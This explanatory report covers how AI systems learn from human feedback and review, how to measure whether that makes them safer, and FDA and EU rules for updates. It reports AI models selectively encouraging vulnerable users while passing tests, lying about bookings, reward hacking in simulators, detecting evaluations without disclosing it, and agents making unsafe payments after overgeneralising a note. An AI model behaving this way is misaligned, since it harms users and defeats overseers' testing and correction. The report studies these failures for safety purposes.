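The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving the other 98% suitable advice. A random sample of its conversations would therefore have looked almost entirely safe. The chatbot also scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

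Two common remedies also worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's results on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

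These experiments used simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. The GPT-4o episode has since shown that excessive agreement can reach a product used by hundreds of millions of people, though OpenAI's account doesn't describe a model that singled out vulnerable users.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026) helps explain when a model will target particular users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a small model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others vote on who was at fault.

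When the model couldn't see what users wanted, it became more agreeable with everyone. It originally told 34% of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. That figure stayed at about 34% when no users in training were validation-seekers, and rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in their share.

The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who weren't, but it had become more willing to reassure both groups. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong gave at-fault posters no measurable protection. Wrongful reassurance rose by 11 points among those who asked and by 13 points among those who didn't.

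When users' goals were stated during training, the model targeted users who wanted validation. It told nearly all of them that they were right, whether or not they were at fault, and it sided with at-fault posters who had other goals less often than before.

Standard tests again missed the change. One of them counted a warm reply as validating even if the reply also pointed out the person's fault. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified a related gap in the tests it reviewed, none of which measured how people perceive sycophantic answers.

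Zhang and colleagues also tested six published models that other teams had trained for empathy. Five of them endorsed posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty more often than the models they were built from did, though other differences in training could explain this. A company can't remove validation-seekers from its user base, but it can estimate how common they are and test the model on cases where agreement would be wrong.

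### When real users expose cheating

In reply to these worries, Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats in a simulator simply gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and will notice when the task isn't done, so each attempt at cheating serves as a bug report.

Cursor reports that using synthetic tasks at large scale led to unexpected reward hacking in a later model, Composer 2.5. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then use tricks there that it doesn't use in production.

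But the reply holds only if users notice the failure, dislike it and react before the next update. Their reaction must also affect the score or reach someone who can change how the score is set.

| Failure | Would users' reactions expose it? |
|---|---|
| A broken tool call | Usually, because the task remains undone, but Cursor's original scoring discarded these cases |
| Needless questions | Partly, because each question may seem reasonable |
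| Flattery | Often not, because many people like it |
| A false report that a booking succeeded | Yes, but perhaps not until the traveller reaches the airport |
| A security hole in an accepted edit | Perhaps months later, or never |
| A leak of someone else's data | Rarely, because the person harmed isn't the one giving feedback |

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough to find out that a program doesn't run, but many security problems take longer to appear. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the developer will judge a finished result. This would help with faults the developer can see in that result.

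The GPT-4o episode both supports and undermines the reply. Real use revealed within days what the tests had missed, but clicks and A/B results from real users had also favoured the update. OpenAI recognised the problem by monitoring early use and internal signals, including users' feedback. Cursor also used monitoring to catch Composer's shift away from editing, and then changed the reward. Live feedback can expose cheating when people investigate it, but may reinforce the cheating if the system only feeds it back into training.

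Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Training on one organisation's reactions could teach a model local standards that no general test contains, but it could also teach the organisation's bad habits. If a team regularly accepts code with passwords written into it, the model will get good scores for writing such code.

### Experts and ordinary users as teachers

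A company could ask experts to judge the model's answers instead of relying on clicks. Experts notice more, but their overall preferences also mix safety with other qualities, and they don't always agree about what is safe.

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices clinicians made between pairs of AI answers to medical questions. For about 5,000 of these choices, the same clinician had also scored both answers for harmlessness. The preferred answer scored no higher than the rejected one in 46% of these comparisons, and lower in 4%.

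The 46% figure is less damning than the title suggests because it includes ties. Clinicians scored the answer they preferred as safer in 54% of comparisons, equally safe in 42% and less safe in 4%. When they scored one answer as safer, they preferred it about 93% of the time (54 / 58). This rate may be inflated, because liking an answer could have led a clinician to give it a higher safety score.

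The ties are a bigger problem for training than the contradictions. Two answers can tie because both are safe or because both are dangerous, and the choice between them doesn't show which. If both recommend a harmful dose, training on that choice still rewards one of them. An answer's length, clarity and completeness also predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than its harmlessness and accuracy did.

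Elhassan and colleagues then reversed each vote in which the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy, which changed the ranking of the models. Neither ranking establishes which model is safest, because the models had not all answered the same questions. But the method shows how a separate safety score can be used to correct a preference before a model is trained on it.

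Ordinary users have more trouble seeing some faults. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge replies that GPT-5.6 had written to distressed posts on Reddit. They told the model to act as a close friend for some replies and as a therapist for others. As a friend, it more often agreed with the poster's view of events or other people, while as a therapist it more often suggested another way to see the situation.

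Ninety-four members of the public rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. When asked to look for endorsement, a majority of raters spotted 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained experts had both identified. The raters were reading about other people's troubles, and someone seeking support for their own might find it even harder to object to a reply that takes their side, though the study didn't test this.

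The experts weren't a precise standard either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance, they agreed with each other at 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the person but at only 0.40 on endorsement. Endorsement can also be right, since some people who complain of unfair treatment have been treated unfairly.

Presentation influences trained professionals too. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users rated chatbots' answers as clearer, more encouraging and more respectful than answers from professionals. The therapists were still reluctant to recommend chatbots for anything beyond general information. A model trained only on their ratings of the answers would have learned nothing about that reluctance.

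Non-experts can teach a model well about their own needs. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a model that was penalized whenever a non-expert user answered one of its questions with "don't care". Training on this signal alone improved the model's alignment score as well as its reward. Users know best which questions matter to them, but that doesn't make them authorities on whether a drug dose is safe or whether code contains a security hole.

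This suggests using different reviewers for different scores. The broker's customers can say whether a reply answered their question, while a coverage specialist checks a sample of replies for false reassurance, including replies that customers liked. The specialist should score that fault directly instead of choosing a favourite reply. Experts can't read millions of conversations, but a model could apply the specialist's criteria more widely if people kept checking its work. Chi and colleagues found that two language models agreed fairly well with the experts' average ratings.

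Some disagreements between experts will remain after more training or clearer instructions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on three psychiatrists who scored 360 AI answers to mental health questions. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where an error could matter most. Interviews showed that each had a coherent clinical philosophy, and the paper suggests that they differed in how much risk they would tolerate and how directive they thought a model should be. Averaging their scores would train the model towards a compromise that none of them recommended.

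## How can we tell whether review has made the system safer?

When the insurance broker wants to know whether its agent has become safer, the easiest figure to look up is the override rate, the share of the agent's actions that reviewers reject. If that rate fell from 3.9% in March to 2.6% in June, the agent seems to have improved.

But the reviewers may only have become less attentive. Suppose that in both months 5% of the agent's proposed actions are unsafe and reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the safe ones, but the share of unsafe actions they catch falls from 40% to 13.6%, the average in Anthropic's test of permission prompts.

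| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions, as a share of all proposed actions | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 13.6% |
| Correct overrides, as a share of all actions | 2% | 0.68% |
| Wrong overrides, as a share of all actions | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| All overrides | 3.9% | 2.58% |
| Unsafe actions that go through, as a share of all actions | 3% | 4.32% |

Correct overrides fall by two thirds although the system has not changed. Clients are worse off, because 44% more unsafe actions now reach them.

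The override rate can also stay the same when the system has become safer. If the agent's unsafe share fell from 5% to 2.5% while better screens raised the catch rate from 40% to 80%, correct overrides would stay at 2%.

### Finding out what reviewers miss

To interpret overrides, the broker needs to know the catch rate, which is the share of unsafe actions that reviewers stop. Ordinary logs overstate this rate. As in Anthropic's test, the broker can plant unsafe actions among the real ones and count how many of the planted actions reviewers stop, provided that none takes effect even if someone approves it.

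With the catch rate known, the broker can work back to the agent's own behaviour:

unsafe share = (override rate − f) / (catch rate − f)

where f is the share of safe actions that reviewers reject. For March this gives (3.9 − 2) / (40 − 2), and for June (2.58 − 2) / (13.6 − 2). Both come to 5%, so the apparent improvement disappears.

The estimate needs many planted cases. If reviewers stop 27 of 200, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 19%, which puts the unsafe share for June between 3.4% and 7.8%. With 1,053 planted cases, the number Anthropic used, the range for the unsafe share narrows to roughly 4.2% to 6%.

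Planted cases also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. If reviewers stop 40% of the broker's planted leaks because they are blatant, but only 13.6% of real ones, the formula gives an unsafe share of 1.5% for June, less than a third of the true figure. Automated monitors have the same problem. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a monitor that looks for cheating by AI models. The institute tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, but still treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

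Blind second review is another way to measure what reviewers miss. A second person judges a random sample of all actions, including approved ones, without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate is the share of the actions the second reviewer flags that the first reviewer also stopped.

We can use Anthropic's figures to check how well this works. The company also gave the 1,053 dangerous commands to its automated check, which stopped 937 of them, including 137 of the 143 that the human testers had stopped. Someone who didn't know that every command was dangerous would have estimated the testers' catch rate as 137 / 937, or 14.6%. The true rate was 143 / 1,053, or 13.6%. The estimate is a little high because the testers and the check tended to catch the same commands. Two people looking at the same uninformative screen would probably overlap more in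 what they miss, and the estimate would then be further off.

Second reviewers make mistakes too, which can make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose they recognise 80% of unsafe actions and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones. If the agent's unsafe share falls from 5% to 2.5%, they will report a fall from 4.95% to about 2.98%, a cut of 40% instead of 50%. Mistakes that favour one version are worse, because they can show an improvement when there was none. The second reviewer should therefore not know whether an action came from the agent before or after it learned.

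### The same cases, with and without the lessons

Even an accurately measured fall in the share of unsafe actions doesn't show that feedback caused it. The agent's work may have become easier, or the supplier may have replaced the underlying model.

If the set of cases changes between measurements, a system can seem to have improved or worsened more than it has. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the delivery company SF Express whose rules developers refined using auditors' decisions. Its accuracy seemed to drop from 81.1% to 77.3%, but the team had switched test sets between the two measurements. On the original set, the later version scored 79.6%.

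A controlled test keeps the model, tools and cases the same and changes only the lessons. The broker could run three versions of its agent:

- one with no lessons
- one with the lessons from human review
- one with shuffled lessons, in which each rule's WHEN part is paired at random with another rule's THEN part

The shuffled version has as much extra text and as many warnings as the version with the real lessons. If the agent does equally well with both, it has probably gained from general reminders to be careful rather than from what the reviewers taught it. Where feedback changes the model's weights, the equivalent test is to train a copy on the same reviews with the approvals and rejections shuffled.

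Each version should then face four kinds of cases:

| Cases | Example at the broker | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | The original email to a colleague who isn't on the claim | Whether the agent kept the lesson |
| Held-out | Another client's medical invoice, sent by chat | Whether the lesson carries over to new situations |
| Boundary | The original attachment, sent to someone who has just joined the claim | Whether the agent knows where the lesson stops |
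| Earlier successes | Renewal letters that the agent has always handled well | Whether learning has damaged something else |

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so each version should attempt each case several times.

Boundary cases may matter most. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which an agent first did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then gave the same model a high-stakes task in a new session, with or without the note. Each of these tasks contained a problem that the agent could discover by checking or should have raised with the user.

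Without the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead unsafely in less than 1% of runs. With the note, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. One agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

If the researchers had tested only repeated cases, they would have recorded a success, because the agents had learned not to bother people about trivial files. The user's feedback was reasonable for that task, but the agents wrongly applied it to payments.

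When the researchers gave the agents the original conversation instead of the note, the unsafe rate was 10% to 60%. The conversation still showed that the user had been talking about a minor chore, so those failures came from how the agents applied it. The rates were usually higher with notes, which suggests that the agents lost something when they wrote the lesson down. A model graded 599 of the notes and rated 93% of them broader than the user's instruction, but a note's breadth didn't reliably predict how much harm it did. An administrator who reads the broker's stored rules would therefore miss some of the dangerous ones.

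These rates don't apply directly to ordinary use. The researchers designed the tasks to reveal harmful effects and loaded the note every time, whereas a real agent might never retrieve it.

Testing how the system learns from bad feedback is also useful. *MemEvoBench* (2026) does this with simulated users who complain when an agent is careful and praise it when it takes a risky shortcut. If the broker's agent becomes less safe after a week of such comments, it is learning to please people, and good results with careful reviewers may not last.

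### Unsafe permissions and over-refusal

A test of safety has to report unsafe permissions and over-refusal separately, because an agent can look safer just by refusing more.

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that filled agents' histories with harmful requests and short refusals. The agents became safer but less useful for legitimate work.

*SafeCoEvo* reports both unsafe outcomes and completed tasks. Its safety layer learned from feedback on a stream of 1,024 tasks while the agent's model stayed fixed. A version that learned nothing had unsafe outcomes in 28.4% of the tasks and completed 43.8%. With learning, unsafe outcomes fell to 14.0% and completed tasks rose to 76.1%, so the system had not become safer just by blocking more.

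The researchers then stopped the system from learning further and tested it on 300 held-out tasks, 200 of them from types of work that were new to it. It had unsafe outcomes in 7.7% of tasks and completed 81.3%. The same agent with an ordinary fixed filter had unsafe outcomes in 24.3% and completed 23.0%.

The system's filter did show a trade-off. On a separate benchmark, further training raised the share of unsafe cases it recognised from 72.8% to 75.5%, but lowered the share of safe cases it accepted from 89.6% to 88.4%. A single accuracy score would have shown only a small gain. As in Kim and colleagues' simulations of LiSA, the feedback came from benchmarks, so the results don't show how well the system would learn from busy or biased reviewers.

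### With and without the reviewer

The broker also needs to know how the agent behaves when nobody reviews it, and how safe the agent and the reviewer are together. One can improve while the other gets worse. For example, lessons from review might reduce the share of the agent's actions that are unsafe from 5% to 4%, but if reviewers relax because they have heard that the agent has improved, more unsafe actions could get through.

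| | Before the lessons | After the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions the agent proposes | 5% | 4% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 13.6% |
| Unsafe actions that go through | 3% | 3.5% |

Clients are less safe than before, even though the agent is safer. At the lower catch rate, the agent's unsafe share would have to fall below about 3.5% for clients to be better off.

The broker can measure the first row by using the matched cases described earlier, with the approval step on and off. It can measure the second row with planted cases. It could also skip approval at random for real actions that do little harm and are easy to reverse, and have someone judge them afterwards.

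The comparison is hard to trust when a model may recognize that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

### What live studies have measured

Some companies have compared a deployed system before and after it learned from people's feedback. They have mostly measured whether it became more accurate or more useful.

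*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Airbnb in which 40 customer-support workers reviewed a language model's suggested replies in more than 5,000 real cases. The workers chose between two suggestions, said whether they had used one and why, and pointed out missing information. After the researchers retrained the system on this feedback, its helpfulness score on later cases rose from 0.658 to 0.713, and workers adopted its suggestions 4.5% more often.

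The measure closest to safety was response correctness, which covered factual accuracy and compliance with company policy. It rose from 0.851 to 0.882. But a version retrained on annotations made outside live work reached 0.868, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on feedback from live cases. The score also doesn't distinguish harmless errors from policy breaches that could hurt a customer.

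The workers' preferences alone were a less reliable training signal. In a separate comparison, training the model on their stronger preferences raised its helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered its citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When the researchers kept only preferred replies that workers had also used, citation accuracy rose to 0.137 and helpfulness fell to 0.718.

SF Express used its system for 22 days to help decide appeals about liability for damaged parcels. Auditors still reviewed every case, and developers used the auditors' decisions to find and correct faulty rules. On a set of 993 cases, accuracy rose from 72.7% with the earlier language-model system to 79.6% with the refined rules.

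However, about three quarters of appeals deserved approval, so a program that approved everything would have scored 74.6% on that set. The developers had also used those cases to refine the rules. On 1,462 held-out cases, the refined rules scored 77.3%, less than one percentage point above the 76.6% that approving everything would have scored. Unlike a program that approves everything, the rules did identify some appeals to reject.

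It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the auditors' lessons, because the company replaced a language model with a fixed program at the same time. When Zha and colleagues gave a language model the same refined rules as written instructions, it scored only 69.8%. In another test, they let a language model decide cases that the rules couldn't settle, and wrong rejections on the held-out set rose from 59 to 140, while overall accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. The study measured agreement with auditors' decisions, so it couldn't detect a mistake that the auditors shared.

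Companies also compare versions by showing them to different groups of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users engaged more with successive versions of a chatbot, although some of the early differences were small enough to be due to chance. Engagement is poor evidence of safety, since OpenAI had favourable A/B tests for the GPT-4o update it later rolled back.

Anthropic came closer to testing safety directly, though outside live use and with feedback from specialist testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the automated check that replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the check, mainly by giving it more information about the files and systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the check again with attacks Anthropic had never seen.

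The improved check caught about half of the held-out attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Suppose it had originally missed 120 of 1,000 attacks. It would now catch 60 of those but miss about 18 others, leaving about 78 misses. Counting only the 60 would overstate the net gain of about 42 by more than 40%. Anthropic doesn't report how many more harmless actions the improved check blocked, so the retest covers only missed attacks, not false alarms.

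### When the people learn: AI Consult in Kenya

When people and AI work together, results may improve because the people have learned. Two studies of AI Consult, a tool used by primary care clinicians in Kenya, illustrate this. Both tested AI advice to clinicians, but neither tested whether the AI learned from the clinicians.

AI Consult runs in the background while a clinician fills in a patient's record. A language model, GPT-4o, checks the entries and shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern or red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

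*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. About half of the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random, had the decision support tool. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated a random sample of 5,666 records. By their ratings, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

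The clinicians could also rate each piece of advice with a button. They gave a thumbs-up in 94.5% of 19,493 ratings, but they rated only 12.5% of the tool's responses, so we can infer little about the rest from this figure.

Among clinicians who had the tool, its first check produced a red alert in 45% of visits at the start of the study and 35% by the end. Someone who saw only those numbers might conclude that the AI had learned to raise fewer false alarms.

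Penda could test this because the tool also ran in shadow mode for the other clinicians, who never saw its alerts. The rate in that group stayed between 45% and 50%. The clinicians who saw the alerts had changed how they worked. The same tool checked both groups, so a change in the tool can't easily explain the difference.

The clinicians may have become better at medicine, or better at writing records that satisfied the tool. Their notes grew longer, and Penda coached them and ranked them by how often they left a red alert unresolved. The blinded physicians' ratings suggest that care improved, but those physicians were judging the same written records. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement.

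Penda also revised the tool's instructions during the first weeks in response to clinicians' comments, for example to stop it from asking for tests that the clinics didn't offer. Thumbs-down ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% afterwards. The advice may have improved, the clinicians may have got used to it, or the most dissatisfied ones may have stopped rating it.

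To separate these effects, someone could run both versions of the tool on stored records from both periods:

| | Records from the first weeks | Records from the last weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | The starting point | Shows what changed in the clinicians' work |
| Revised instructions | Shows what changed in the tool | Shows both changes together |

Blinded physicians would then judge both the advice and the records, since a tool that raises fewer alerts might be missing more problems. The insurance broker could do the same with its agent, because staff may learn to phrase requests more carefully or to keep sensitive files away from the agent.

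The second study, a randomised trial published in 2026, tested whether the tool improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription.

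Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are failures divided by non-failures, and a ratio below 1 means the odds of failure were lower with the tool.

The unadjusted ratio is about 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool. Adjustment can reverse the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other. Since the adjusted interval includes 1, the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure, but it did not rule out a modest benefit.

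The clinicians' work nevertheless improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to find the diagnosis appropriate, the notes complete and the treatment plan suitable when the clinician had used the tool.

Better work may not produce a measurable difference in outcomes. Most of these patients avoided treatment failure with or without the tool, which left little room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Later calculations suggested that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would require more than 100,000 patients.

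The broker would face the same difficulty if it waited for real leaks. If it checked 300 of the agent's emails and found no leak, it could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below 1%. Held-out and planted cases supply far more unsafe situations to learn from, but they measure the agent's behavior rather than harm to clients.

Outcomes that depend on people's own judgement can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients may have been satisfied because they left with the medicine they expected. A company that counted returning customers as a sign of safety would have rewarded the worse prescribing.

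The trial also shows what might happen if AI Consult learned from its users. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified. If Penda had trained the tool to avoid giving advice that clinicians ignored, suppression bias would probably have resulted, as in the heart-failure example.

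## Who decides when a lesson takes effect?

A lesson, however well tested, has no effect until someone puts it into use. Cursor can turn developers' reactions into new model weights within five hours, while at Uber a person approves each change to the filter's rules. The two companies differ in how quickly a lesson takes effect and in who can stop it.

### Timing, authority and scope

An immediate update spares the next customer the same mistake. This makes sense when the correction is easy to verify, as with a wrong telephone number. Collecting lessons into batches takes longer, but it lets someone test the lessons together and notice when two of them conflict.

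More people should be able to report a problem than to change the system. A talk in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues describes how ordinary users find harms that formal audits miss, particularly harms to marginalised groups. The insurance broker should therefore accept reports from clients as well as staff. But one person's report shouldn't be enough to change a rule for everyone, so someone with authority has to decide how to respond.

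How much authority that person needs depends on how far the lesson reaches:

| Lesson at the broker | Whom it affects | Who could approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Write shorter summaries for one employee | That employee | The employee |
| Put the claim number first in the claims team's emails | The team | The team's manager |
| Check that a colleague is on the claim before sending client details | All staff and clients | The compliance officer |
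| Ask before sending any attachment, at every company that uses the agent | All the supplier's customers | The supplier, after tests with several customers |

The number of users a setting applies to can be a poor guide to who should approve it. If an employee tells the agent to stop asking before it sends client files, the setting applies to one user, but the clients bear the risk, so the employee shouldn't be able to approve it alone.

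Langer and colleagues also write that effective oversight of a system requires a person with enough control over it, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. The same conditions apply to anyone who approves lessons. For example, a compliance officer who can approve a new rule but sees only a one-line summary of it lacks the relevant facts.

### A hospital alert that staff keep dismissing

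Suppose software in an intensive care unit gives each patient a risk score and sounds an alert when the score reaches 60. In three months it produces 1,000 alerts. Of these, 400 had scores between 60 and 70, and staff dismissed 390 of the 400. The system proposes raising the threshold to 70. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The dismissals show that staff found the alerts unhelpful, but not that the patients were safe. The hospital needs clinicians to read the patients' charts without knowing which alerts their colleagues dismissed. They should look for treatment as well as deterioration, because an alert can seem false when someone acted on it in time.

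The clinicians find 110 real emergencies, 100 of which had triggered an alert. Twelve of those 100 came from the group that the new threshold would silence. They also notice that 250 of the 400 low-scoring alerts concerned patients just out of surgery, and only one of those was a real emergency. This suggests a narrower lesson:

| | Current rule | Threshold of 70 for everyone | Threshold of 70 only after surgery |
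|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 600 | 750 |
| False alarms | 900 | 512 | 651 |
| Emergencies that trigger an alert, out of 110 | 100 | 88 | 99 |
| Sensitivity (share of emergencies that trigger an alert) | 90.9% | 80.0% | 90.0% |

The hospital decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most two percentage points of sensitivity. The original proposal loses almost 11 points, so it fails, even though staff had dismissed nearly all the alerts it would remove.

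The narrower rule loses only 0.9 points, but that figure rests on one extra miss in 110 emergencies, and the true loss could plausibly be as high as 4.2 points. The rule also came from these records, so they can't test it fairly. The supplier runs both rules on records from other hospitals, containing 600 emergencies. The narrower rule misses five that the current one catches, a loss of 0.8 points with a plausible upper limit of about 1.7, so it passes.

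Three people then sign. The unit's senior doctor confirms that the rule makes clinical sense. A patient safety officer confirms that the evidence meets the limit set in advance. The supplier confirms that the software applies the rule correctly and that the law allows the change. The staff who dismissed the alerts should give their views, but they shouldn't be the only ones to sign, because fewer alerts make their work easier.

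The new rule first runs in shadow mode, then on one unit, then throughout the hospital. The old rule keeps running silently, because otherwise nobody could tell which emergencies it would have caught.

The hospital also decides in advance what will trigger a reversal. It could restore the old rule if, among the next 100 emergencies, the old rule catches three that the new one misses. If the true loss is 0.8 percentage points, the hospital has about a 5% chance of reversing the change unnecessarily. If the loss is 5 points, it has about an 88% chance of catching the problem. If even one patient dies after a silenced alert, the hospital should suspend the new rule at once while someone investigates.

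To reverse a lesson, the hospital needs a record of the reviews behind it, the test results, the people who approved it, where it applies, and which version it replaced. Restoring the old threshold is easy, but it doesn't repair what happened while the new one was in use. The system may have learned other lessons from patients whose alerts it had silenced. The hospital should mark the feedback from that period and recheck anything that depended on it.

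### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

In the United States, a hospital and its supplier may not be free to make such a change on their own. If the software is a medical device, a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, federal law has also allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

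The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- **A description of modifications** lists a limited number of specific changes. It states whether software or people will make them, how often, and whether every device will change in the same way. If devices will differ between hospitals, the plan has to explain which local conditions justify that.
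- **A modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the new version also covers labelling and quality-system duties and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

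One of the FDA's examples closely resembles the hospital alert. A manufacturer wants to retrain a patient monitor to produce fewer false alarms, while keeping its sensitivity within a set margin of the original device's. The retrained model passes the planned tests, so the manufacturer updates the label, tells users and releases it. In a second version, the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

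| Change to the monitor | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data to reduce false alarms | Yes, with set limits on lost sensitivity |
| Accepting the same signal from another make of sensor | Possibly |
| Use in a particular group within the original patient population, after training on more data from that group | Possibly |
| A newly discovered ability that the plan doesn't mention | No |
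| A new intended use | No |

These examples are hypothetical, and the FDA notes that they don't describe any authorised device. They show how the scheme should work, but not whether it has made devices safer.

Some of the questions in the guidance address problems that arise when a system learns from human review. The FDA asks how manufacturers will keep developers from gradually learning the contents of a test set they reuse. It also asks whether mistakes in the clinicians' reference answers might coincide with the device's mistakes, which could easily happen if the clinicians who judge an alert have already seen it. Other questions concern malicious changes to the training data, tracking adverse events for each update, and criteria for restoring an earlier version.

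The FDA will consider plans in which software updates itself automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set firm boundaries on such updates. Whether or not updates are automatic, the agency reviews the plan and leaves the manufacturer to judge each later result against it. The FDA doesn't intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, even when the manufacturer next applies for something else. This makes updates faster, but much then depends on the manufacturer's own testing.

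A device that departs from the plan generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. The law also limits gradual drift across the market. A company seeking clearance on the grounds that its product resembles an existing device must compare the product with that device as it was before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version.

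### Learning after sale under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of a high-risk system between the provider, which develops it, and the deployer, which uses it. As the legal talk in Langer and colleagues' report explains, the provider decides which oversight measures the system needs, builds some into the product and leaves others to the deployer. The deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the system, and support them. The act contains few technical details about how oversight should work, and none of these duties requires the system to learn from an override.

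Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. The hospital alert software could create such a loop. If it silences an alert, staff might not check the patient, and the chart would show no sign of trouble. The software could then treat that chart as proof that the alert was unnecessary.

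Article 43 normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the act's requirements, after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. But a learning system doesn't need one for changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation. As in the FDA's approach, the provider describes the future change while someone is still examining the product.

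Article 72 requires providers to follow a written monitoring plan after sale, collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life. This monitoring could reveal a bad lesson, provided the data include harms that users don't report.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, but did not change the provisions on oversight, feedback loops and planned changes. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

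| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements start to apply to high-risk uses listed in the act, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements start to apply to high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

The act's requirements on human oversight and feedback loops therefore don't yet bind anyone in December 2026. The broker's email agent probably won't count as high-risk even after these dates, so the broker would have to set most of its own rules for approving lessons.

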